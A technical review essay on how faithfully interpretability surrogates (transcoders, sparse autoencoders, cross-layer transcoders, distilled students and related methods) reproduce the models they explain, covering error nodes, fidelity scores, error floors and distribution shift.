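Testing each transcoder separately gives changes of −0.49 and 0, which do not sum to the true total of −0.30. Here the second transcoder partly cancels the first one's error, but in other cases it could make that error larger.

The order of replacement affects both the inputs a transcoder receives and the layers its errors pass through. When layers are replaced from first to last, each transcoder after the first receives inputs altered by earlier transcoders, but its errors pass through the original's later layers. When they are replaced from last to first, each transcoder receives the original's activations, but its errors pass through other transcoders. This is why the first transcoder's error of 0.1 has an effect of 0.49 in one order and 0.30 in the other.

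The Shapley value would remove this dependence on order, but it requires an output for every subset of MLP layers. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 MLP layers and 2¹⁷ (131,072) subsets. Running only the two orders in the table would take 32 partly replaced models and show roughly how much the layers interact.

Altered inputs are a problem because transcoders are trained on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, they receive activations that other transcoders helped produce, much as a student language model must continue its own text.

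Small losses at each layer can add up to a large one. If each of the 17 replacements independently kept the most likely next token the same 96% of the time, all 17 together would keep it the same only 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). Errors are not independent in practice, but Ameisen and colleagues also measured a 50% match for their largest CLT. Smaller CLTs and separate transcoders for each layer matched less often.

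### Error nodes make the match exact on one input

A replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the divisors that its normalisation layers use to rescale the stream.
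2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and fix the attention patterns and divisors at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Each such correction is an error node.

The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The first layer's input is unchanged, so the transcoder's prediction plus the correction equals the original MLP output. The next layer then receives the same input as in the original, and so on through to the output.

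With attention and normalisation held fixed, each feature's input, before its threshold is applied, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" through features for naming a sport, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" through features related to basketball.

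The error nodes show at which layers and tokens the unexplained part enters and what it influences. In the two-layer example with x = 1, the first error node is 0.1 and the second is 0. The output of 6 splits into 3 from the input, 2.7 from the first transcoder and 0.3 from the first error node, including what each contributes through the second transcoder. This split doesn't depend on the order in which layers are replaced, because every error is measured on the original model's activations. But removing the same 0.1 from the original model would lower its output by 0.49, not 0.3, because the graph traces the error through the transcoders, which can respond to it differently from the layers they replace.

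An error node has no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show what caused it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features involved in the refusal came from.

The exact match is also no evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that output zero for every input would match just as exactly, with the error nodes supplying all of the original's MLP outputs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

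If x changes from 1 to 2 in the example, the original model outputs 4 + 16 = 20. The local replacement model, with its corrections still set for x = 1, outputs 11.7. It would output 11.4 without them, so the corrections remove only 0.3 of the 8.6 gap.

The surrogate and the original model also respond differently to small internal changes. In Ameisen and colleagues' test of mechanistic faithfulness, the effects of such changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

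### Two scores for the unexplained part

A local replacement model's output always matches the original model's, so its quality has to be judged by how much it depends on its error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. To compute them, they take the absolute value of every edge in the graph and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output.

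- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.
- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

If a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each feature and the output receive 20% of their input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8, because 80% of the input at every step comes from tokens or features. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because it includes only the influence that traces back to the token without reaching an error node at any of the three steps.

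Longer chains therefore lower the replacement score even when each step is explained equally well. This seems to account for most of the difference between two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

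On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This calculation is rough because it combines two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter. A CLT can shorten a path by skipping steps that the original model takes.

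Neither score measures how much the output would change without the error nodes, so a replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the replacement model's output is 61% correct. Because the scores use absolute values, two large contributions that cancel still count as two large influences. Matching the original model's next token, which the replacement model does 50% of the time, is a more demanding test because one bad error anywhere in the model can change the answer.

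### Full replacement in an image model

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers had not adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect what a model generates. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measure this effect for transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, running the same network at each step. The result is a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into an image.

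The network has 57 blocks, and the first 19 have separate MLP layers for the text and the image. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both MLP layers in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in total, and left the other 41 blocks intact. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and also receives the current step as an input. The text transcoders they retrained without this input had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

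The transcoders' training loss uses normalised error because typical output size varies about 13-fold across layers and steps. With plain squared error, equally good fits could differ about 170-fold in loss. After training, the normalised errors were between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image layers and between 0.001 and 0.011 for the text layers.

With all 32 transcoders in place and no error terms, the final latents for 512 prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's. The pictures kept their overall composition, objects and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. For two latents of equal length, a cosine of 0.784 means that the squared distance between them is 43% of the squared length of either. That is more than the normalised error of any single transcoder, although the two measures are not quite the same. A baseline, such as the similarity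 between two pictures of the same scene generated from different noise, would make 0.784 easier to judge.

Mazur and colleagues also tested local replacement models, replacing one step at a time. These models include error terms, so they should match the original model exactly apart from rounding. The cosine similarity was 1.000 at the last step but 0.985 at the first, because the three remaining steps amplified the rounding differences. So even tiny errors can grow when a network runs repeatedly on its own output.

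In their attribution graphs for image features, error nodes accounted for 30% of the contribution to the feature under study and earlier features accounted for 46%. Some of that 30% comes from cutting the graph off to save computing time. For text features, where reconstruction was much better, earlier features accounted for 84%.

These graphs were still useful for choosing which features to change. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red and three others from its graph, and got the requested colour in 82% of pictures across eight similar prompts, compared with 36% without the change. Choosing the other three features by how often they were active alongside the red one gave 77%, which is not significantly lower, but this method destroyed the object more often (22% against 14%). An incomplete graph can therefore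 help identify features that matter, even though a picture generated entirely through the transcoders would differ in its details.

### Why one study reports 98% agreement

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a far closer match for language models. They study how Qwen-3 models decide what to store in a long-term memory, what to update and what to recall, using a set of transcoders that cover every MLP layer. They compared each replacement model with its original on 50 prompts for each of these three tasks:

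| Qwen-3 model | Same most likely token | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 billion | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 billion | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 billion | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% agreement is 148 matches and 97.3% is 146, so the four sizes differ by at most two matches.

These figures are not comparable with the 50% for the 18-layer model. Mao and colleagues compared one token per prompt, where a fixed template narrows the choice. In the updating task, for example, the next token begins one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

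It is also unclear whether the test included error terms. Mao and colleagues do not mention them when describing the test, but the replacement model they use to trace features includes them. With error terms, the match would be exact apart from rounding, however poor the transcoders were. That could explain the very low KL divergences, though highly predictable tokens could also produce them.

Whether the test included error terms affects one of their main findings. In the smallest model, they detected features that cause its decisions about updating memory, but none that cause it to extract or recall facts. They cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test included error terms, it cannot rule that out, because the error terms would have supplied whatever the transcoders missed. Repeating the test on the same prompts without error terms would show whether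 the transcoders are good enough to support the finding.

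## Would a larger or less sparse surrogate close the gap?

The class limit covers two problems, a surrogate that is too small and one that has the wrong form, and a larger surrogate reliably fixes only the first. Enlarging a surrogate can mean using a deeper tree, a student with more parameters, or a transcoder with more features or with more of them active at once.

Two simple functions show the difference between a surrogate that is too small and one that has the wrong form. For x² on [0,1], a single straight line is too small. It leaves a gap of 1/180, while two lines, each covering half the interval, leave 1/2,880, and m lines on equal intervals leave 1/(180m⁴). For x₁ × x₂, with the inputs varying independently over [0,1], a linear surrogate has the wrong form. The best one leaves a gap of 1/144, and replacing its straight lines with curves of any shape does not reduce the gap as long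 as the surrogate only adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₂. Including a single product term removes the gap.

For a large neural network, researchers have to fit surrogates of several sizes and look at how the gap changes.

### Covering fewer inputs

A surrogate meant as an explanation becomes less useful as it grows, because people can't read a tree with hundreds of leaves. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the trade-off between fidelity and complexity as a frontier, the highest fidelity available at each level of complexity. In their toy example, a decision tree of depth 5 with seven leaves matches the original model on 92% of inputs across the range of the data. Getting above 92% requires either a more complex tree or a smaller region to explain. They call the extent of that region coverage, and treat it as a third quantity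 to trade against fidelity and complexity.

A surrogate can match its model more closely over a smaller region. For example, a line fitted to x² on an interval of width w has a gap of w⁴/180, so halving the interval cuts the gap 16-fold. Fitting two lines, one to each half of the original interval, gives the same reduction.

Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to a neural network trained on two half-moons. They set each regression's coverage by the radius of a circle around the input, and usually drew 2,000 points evenly from inside it. The regressions became more faithful as the radius shrank, but changed little between the two smallest radii. The first variable's coefficient was positive at the largest radius and negative at the smaller ones. On a diabetes dataset, where the lasso limited the number of variables, surrogates for smaller regions could generally reach higher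 accuracy and began to need fewer variables.

A surrogate that scores higher over a smaller region doesn't help someone who needs to explain a larger one. Poyiadzi and colleagues accept this, and recommend looking at explanations over a range of radii instead of searching for the right one. Their experiments are small, and don't show how steep the trade-off between score and radius is for an original model with hundreds of variables.

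Shrinking the region can also show that the surrogate has the wrong form. If the surrogate compares a single variable with a threshold, and the original's boundary runs diagonally through the centre of the circle, the best threshold misclassifies a quarter of the circle at every radius. A logistic regression misclassifies nothing, because it can tilt its boundary to match.

### Stronger teachers, worse students

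In distillation, whether a student is too small depends on the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1. The formula is:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

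L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's cross-entropy on real text, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by training on the text without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants. The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens, and the factors before it set how much the teacher's strength matters. The teacher's own size and training data affect the student only through L_T.

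The fitted constants give these losses for a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion training tokens:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.480 |
| 2.2 | 2.452 |
| 2.0 | 2.468 |

The middle teacher is the best here, but the differences are no larger than the formula's typical error of up to about 1%, so the table only illustrates the shape of the curve. The training runs are better evidence, because in them students also got worse once their teachers became too strong, an effect known as the capacity gap.

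Busbridge and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher. It rose with the teacher's strength in every case, so fidelity fell even over the range where the students were getting better at predicting text.

They explain the capacity gap with a simple model in which teacher and student each have a limited total size to divide among components of the truth. Suppose the truth is (1, 1), both models have length at most 1, and the student can represent only the first component. A teacher that also uses only the first component learns (1, 0), and the student copies it exactly. A more capable teacher that uses both components learns (0.71, 0.71), which cuts its error from 1 to 0.41. The student can copy only the first 0.71, so its error rises from 1 to 1.04 and its distance from the teacher rises from 0 to 0.71. The student does worse because the stronger teacher uses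 part of its limited size on a component the student cannot learn.

Small networks trained on an artificial puzzle showed the same reversal, both when the teacher was wider and when it had trained on more data, so more data can make a teacher too strong, as greater size can. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size of teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when every teacher's training compute is used optimally.

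The formula can't show that a large enough student would copy its teacher. L_S approaches L_T as N and D grow without limit because Busbridge and colleagues chose a formula with that property. A student could also match its teacher's loss and still produce different outputs. Finally, they use "capacity" to cover both what a student can represent and how well it can be optimised, and self-distillation shows that these are separate problems.

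Students larger than their teachers provide more direct evidence. On a moderate number of tokens some of them beat the teacher, and with more tokens their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. This is what we would expect if the student were gradually learning to copy. (The formula itself has no room for a student that beats its teacher, since everything it adds to L_T is positive.)

### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

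A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can grow in two ways. It can have more features in total, which is its width, or more features active at once, whose average number is called L0. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their SAEs with a law that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes as:

error = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here n is the width and k is L0. The first term vanishes as the SAE gets wider, but B(k) remains, so the law predicts that at a fixed L0 no width will remove all the error.

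Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what this remaining error consists of. For an activation x, they fitted a matrix b that predicts the SAE's error from x, and split the error in two:

x − SAE(x) = bx + remainder

They call bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They reason that if the features lie in perpendicular directions and the SAE has learned all but one, its error is the missing feature's contribution, which a matrix can extract exactly by projecting x onto the missing direction. If the SAE instead gives a learned feature the wrong strength, for example by setting weak activations to zero, no matrix can reproduce the error exactly.

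They fitted the matrices on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x. If the matrix had only been correcting for reconstructions that were too short, the predicted error would have pointed the same way as x, and the similarity would have been near 1.

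In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant, both for individual tokens and on average. In some other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more active features also reduced the nonlinear error. So a wider SAE seems to reduce mainly the linear error, while a less sparse one reduces both.

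### Do the two parts differ in kind?

A matrix will split almost any error into two parts, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the parts behave differently.

If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear function of the activation should predict the vector's squared length well. Across 329 SAEs, this prediction was noticeably better for the linear error than for the nonlinear error. For one SAE, chosen because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, a new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The features from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Adding either error back into the model recovered a share of the lost performance roughly proportional to that error's size, so the nonlinear error also hurts performance.

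The differences are all in the same direction, but they are modest. An SAE could still explain 41% of the nonlinear part, which suggests that this part is a mixture of structure SAEs can capture and structure they can't.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear error is mostly unlearned features plus dense structure that no sparse sum can capture, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE itself. To check, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations with known features, then added noise either to those activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without added noise, so it depends on real activations resembling the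 SAE's reconstructions.

Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error have not established its cause. If the SAE introduces this error through poorly chosen feature activations, better activations should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the learned features and searched for better activations on each input. This reduced total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted another 4–14% of the nonlinear error, which leaves most of it without a known remedy.

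### What an error floor proves

A floor in a scaling curve is an extrapolation. Suppose SAEs with relative widths n of 1, 4 and 16 have errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The curves 0.10 + 0.20/√n and 0.30/(1 + ½log₄ n) both pass through all three points, but as n grows, the first approaches 0.10 and the second approaches zero. At width 64 they give 0.125 and 0.12, which would be hard to tell apart in practice.

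Even a real floor applies only to what the researchers held fixed. B(k) depends on the number of active features, so it may be a limit on sparsity rather than on sparse sums in general. It also depends on which SAE training finds, which may not be the best one of that width. In toy experiments, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs stopped using extra features after about two per dimension when the data varied in distance from the origin. By contrast, the 1/144 floor for x₁ × x₂ is proven, because the algebra covers every surrogate of that form.

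Error that keeps falling as a surrogate grows doesn't prove that the surrogate has the right form. Adding line segments will always bring a piecewise-linear surrogate closer to x², although no segment is a parabola. Transcoders do something similar with addition. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* describes features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. A large enough lookup table would still give the right answers, but it might need an astronomical number of entries.

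Some of this guesswork can be avoided when the original model's computation is known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), every MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder trained on such a layer reached 3.8 times lower error than an SAE, and the vectors it learned were closer to the true ones. Researchers can compare learned vectors with true ones to check whether a surrogate has found the right parts, which they can't tell from an error curve.

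### Changing the form instead of the size

A more practical test is to change the form while keeping the size nearly constant. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, did this by adding one matrix to the transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The new term, W_skip x, is a skip connection, which multiplies the input by a single matrix and adds the result to the output. It was added because a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input in at most 32 independent directions, whereas an MLP layer can respond in many more.

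They measured how much the original model's cross-entropy rose when each surrogate replaced an MLP layer's output:

| Original model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

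On Pythia 160M with 32 active features, the skip connection cut the transcoder's loss increase by about 40% while adding only about 1% to its parameters. Adding 1% more features instead would be very unlikely to achieve the same reduction. Doubling the number of active features raised the plain transcoder's loss increase from 1.23% to 1.46%. This could be due to either poor training or the mismatch between the squared error it was trained on and the loss in the table.

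The skip transcoder's features were about as interpretable as the plain transcoder's, as measured by how well a language model could predict where each feature would be active from a written description. But this score doesn't cover the skip matrix, which is dense and which Paulo and colleagues left for future work to interpret. Part of the improvement therefore comes from moving computation into a component that nobody has explained.

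Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, changed the form further. Their surrogate, a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), is:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

Each transform t has a condition, φ(eₜ·x − bₜ), that is zero for most inputs. When it is nonzero, the transform multiplies the input by its own matrix UₜVₜ. A transcoder feature always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, but a transform's contribution can change direction with the input. One transform could therefore produce many additions that would each need a separate transcoder feature.

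Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds of surrogate, MOLTs and transcoders, on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At equal L0, even the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Each fourfold increase in compute doubled the number of parameters, so those transcoders were 32 times as large. The transcoders' error was also levelling off, though Lindsey and colleagues warn that poor tuning might be the reason.

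This is strong evidence that size was not the transcoders' main problem. But comparing at equal L0 favors the transforms, because each counts as one unit even though its matrix can act in as many as 512 independent directions. The conditions were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but it was often harder to work out what the transforms do. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a similar mixture, whose matrices can act in every direction but share many of their parameters.

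### A class limit that can be computed

The restriction to a few directions lets us calculate one kind of class limit. A layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, describes its response to any small change in input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) computes the best approximation to the MLP's Jacobian that uses only as many independent directions as the transcoder has active features. No transcoder with the same L0 can have a Jacobian with a higher cosine similarity to the MLP's than this approximation has.

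If an MLP responded equally strongly in 100 directions, a transcoder with 25 active features could reach a similarity of at most √(25/100), or 0.5. With 64 active features, the ceiling would be 0.8. A transcoder that scores close to its ceiling needs more active features or a different form to improve, while one that scores far below it has some other problem, such as its training data or objective.

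More width does not raise this ceiling, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it may not bring transcoders closer to it either. On the 18-layer model, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's appeared to fall as transcoders grew. The similarity was higher and more stable for MOLTs.

### Sizes and sparsity in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection varies width, sparsity and form separately:

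| Surrogate | Where | Features | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders | Every layer | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Transcoders | Four layers per model | 16,000 to 256,000 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Residual-stream SAEs | Four layers per model | 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Two smallest models | 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 |

McDougall and colleagues evaluated the collection on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, measuring normalised error and the rise in the model's cross-entropy. For residual-stream SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, greater width and higher L0 both improved fidelity but had no significant effect on how interpretable the features were. The transcoders and cross-layer transcoders come with and without skip connections, which lowered the normalised error at a given L0 for both kinds.

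Normalised error was roughly similar for SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but cross-entropy consistently rose more for the residual stream. A width or L0 that gives an acceptable reconstruction in one part of the model may therefore raise cross-entropy too much in another. McDougall and colleagues list as open problems how much SAEs miss, how much that matters in practice, and whether the dark matter contains truly nonlinear features.

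## What happens on inputs the surrogate was not fitted to?

A surrogate can match the original closely on its fitting distribution and poorly elsewhere, as with the line fitted to x² or LIME's lines fitted to texts with missing words. Researchers measure this mismatch by fitting a surrogate on one kind of input and testing it on another. Some then try to repair the surrogate using the new inputs, and how well that works is evidence about what caused the mismatch.

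### Simplified transformers and unfamiliar brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplifying transformers in the ways people often do to understand them. Their first model had two layers and learned to continue sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (a key) and attending most to the best match.

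They simplified this layer in three ways:

- Keep only the strongest directions in the keys and queries, as measured on 1,000 training sequences.
- Replace each key and query with the nearest of a few typical vectors, found by clustering the same data.
- Give all the attention to the single best match, which requires no data.

The original model predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on arrangements it had never seen, and about 75% correctly on a test set with deeper nesting than in training. On familiar arrangements, a version with only 4 of the 32 dimensions matched the original model's predictions nearly 100% of the time. It matched them much less often on new arrangements and deeper nesting, as did the clustered version.

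These two simplifications made the original look worse at generalising than it is. An eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. One of the strongest directions separates odd depths from even ones, so the simplified models kept that distinction but blurred finer ones. They also tended to attend to a bracket an even number of places away from the right one. The third simplification made the original look better than it is, because it matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

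Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seems to copy such names. Reducing it to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement on those names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

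But unfamiliar inputs do not always cause a gap. No gap appeared on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. Nor did one appear on a test in which models had to use the verb "jump" in new combinations, though longer commands of the same kind produced a small gap.

Two causes could explain the bracket results. The training sequences may not have contained the directions that matter at greater depths (distribution mismatch), in which case adding deeper sequences to the fitting data would help. Or a direction may matter for the answer but vary too little to be among the strongest, so the method discards it even when the sample includes deep nesting. More data would not help in that case. Refitting the same number of dimensions on deeper sequences would help to tell these causes apart.

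### Splitting the loss on shifted text

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim et al., 2026) formally decomposes the gap between surrogate and model for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Both surrogates have an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a dictionary, the matrix W whose columns are the features' output vectors.

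Let h be the activation that the surrogate should reproduce, and M the average of hhᵀ over the new text. The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that hold most of the activations' squared length. Π_new is the projection onto the top r of these, and Π_dec is the projection onto the r leading directions of the dictionary. The loss of a projection Π is:

L(Π) = average of ‖h − Πh‖² over the new text

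It splits exactly into two parts:

L(Π_dec) = L(Π_new) + [L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new)]

Lim and colleagues call the first part irreducible, because no projection onto r directions can do better, and the second part explainer-dependent. In terms of the basic identity, the irreducible part is the class limit for projections of that size. The explainer-dependent part combines distribution mismatch with every other reason the dictionary's leading directions might be wrong.

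They then bound the explainer-dependent part by the distance between the two subspaces, Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They call Δ the faithfulness gap, but "subspace gap" describes it better. With λ₁ to λ_d for the eigenvalues of M from largest to smallest:

½(λ_r − λ_{r+1})Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new) ≤ ½(λ₁ − λ_d)Δ²

Suppose activations have two dimensions with eigenvalues 9 and 1, r is 1, and the dictionary's leading direction is 30° away from the best one. The irreducible part of the loss is 1. The explainer-dependent part is (9 − 1) × sin²30°, which is 2, so the total loss is 3. Δ² = 2 sin²30° = 0.5, and both bounds equal 2. With hundreds of dimensions, the bounds can be far apart.

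A second result limits how far a shift can move the best subspace. The distance between the best subspaces for the old and new text is at most 2/γ times the change in M, where γ is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues on the old text. When Lim and colleagues rotated and rescaled the inputs to a small artificial network by increasing amounts, this distance and the surrogate's reconstruction error both grew.

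### A repair in two steps

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) changes the dictionary but not the encoder, so the same features are active with the same strengths as before. It needs only unlabelled activations from the new text.

1. Rotate the dictionary's r leading directions onto the r best directions for the new text. The rotated dictionary is W̃ = U_new T U_decᵀ W, where the columns of U_new and U_dec are the two sets of directions and T is the rotation that keeps W̃ closest to W. This makes the subspace gap zero, apart from sampling error.
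2. Refit the dictionary V and a constant b to the new activations by minimising

average of ‖h − Vz − b‖² + λ₁‖(I − Π_new)V‖² + λ₂‖V − W̃‖²

Here z is the list of feature activations, and λ₁ and λ₂ are now penalty weights. The first penalty discourages features that point outside the new subspace, and the second keeps the dictionary close to the rotated one. A formula gives the solution, so GAE needs no gradient training.

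Lim and colleagues tested GAE on surrogates for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The new text was web pages from after each model's training, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. Their main causal score, normalised comprehensiveness (nComp), is:

nComp = (logit with all features − logit without the top 32) / |logit with all features − logit with none|

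The logit is that of a target token. Scores can exceed 1, because the remaining features may push the logit the other way. If it is 10 with all features, 2 without the top 32 and 5 with none, nComp is 8/5, or 1.6. These are the scores for transcoders:

| Original and new text | Unrepaired | Best other method | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web pages | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
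| GPT-2, misleading prompts | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia, newer web pages | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, misleading prompts | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

The other methods include retraining the transcoder on 100 million tokens of new text and adding a second surrogate to predict the first one's errors. GAE also changed the original's cross-entropy least in five of the six cases. GAE took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Retraining took about 39 minutes and 4 hours, respectively. GAE usually did best for sparse autoencoders too, though retraining narrowly beat it on a few scores for Pythia. On a public autoencoder for the larger Llama 3.1 8B, nComp rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

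A high nComp is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem, because all three logits come from the surrogate's own reconstruction. The score measures how much of the surrogate's effect depends on a few features, not whether the original relies on them. Lim and colleagues also chose GAE's settings partly by nComp on held-out new text, which may have given GAE an advantage on this measure.

### Does the subspace gap explain the failure?

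If the shift causes the subspace gap, the gap should be small on familiar text. Lim and colleagues measured it with r = 64, where the largest possible value is 11.31:

| Surrogate | Familiar text | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
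| Pythia autoencoder | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The gap for transcoders grows substantially on the filings and the misleading prompts, while most of the gap for autoencoders is already present before the inputs shift. A random subspace would have a gap of about 10.8 for GPT-2 and 11.1 for Pythia, so on the filings the autoencoders' leading directions are no closer to the best ones than random directions would be.

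The explainer-dependent share of the loss doesn't show that the shift is the cause either. It exceeds 0.99 for both originals on the filings and the misleading prompts, but for Pythia's autoencoder it is also about 0.99 on familiar text, where there is no shift. (For GPT-2's autoencoder it is 0.51 on familiar text.) The share is close to 1 whenever the irreducible part is small compared with the explainer-dependent part, whatever the reason for the misalignment.

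The projection loss also differs from the surrogate's actual reconstruction error. Suppose most activations point east, and a dictionary has one feature pointing east and a thousand pointing north. The dictionary's leading direction is north, so the projection loss is large, yet the surrogate can reproduce the eastward activations exactly with its one eastward feature. The dictionaries in these experiments have 32 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and can use far more than r directions.

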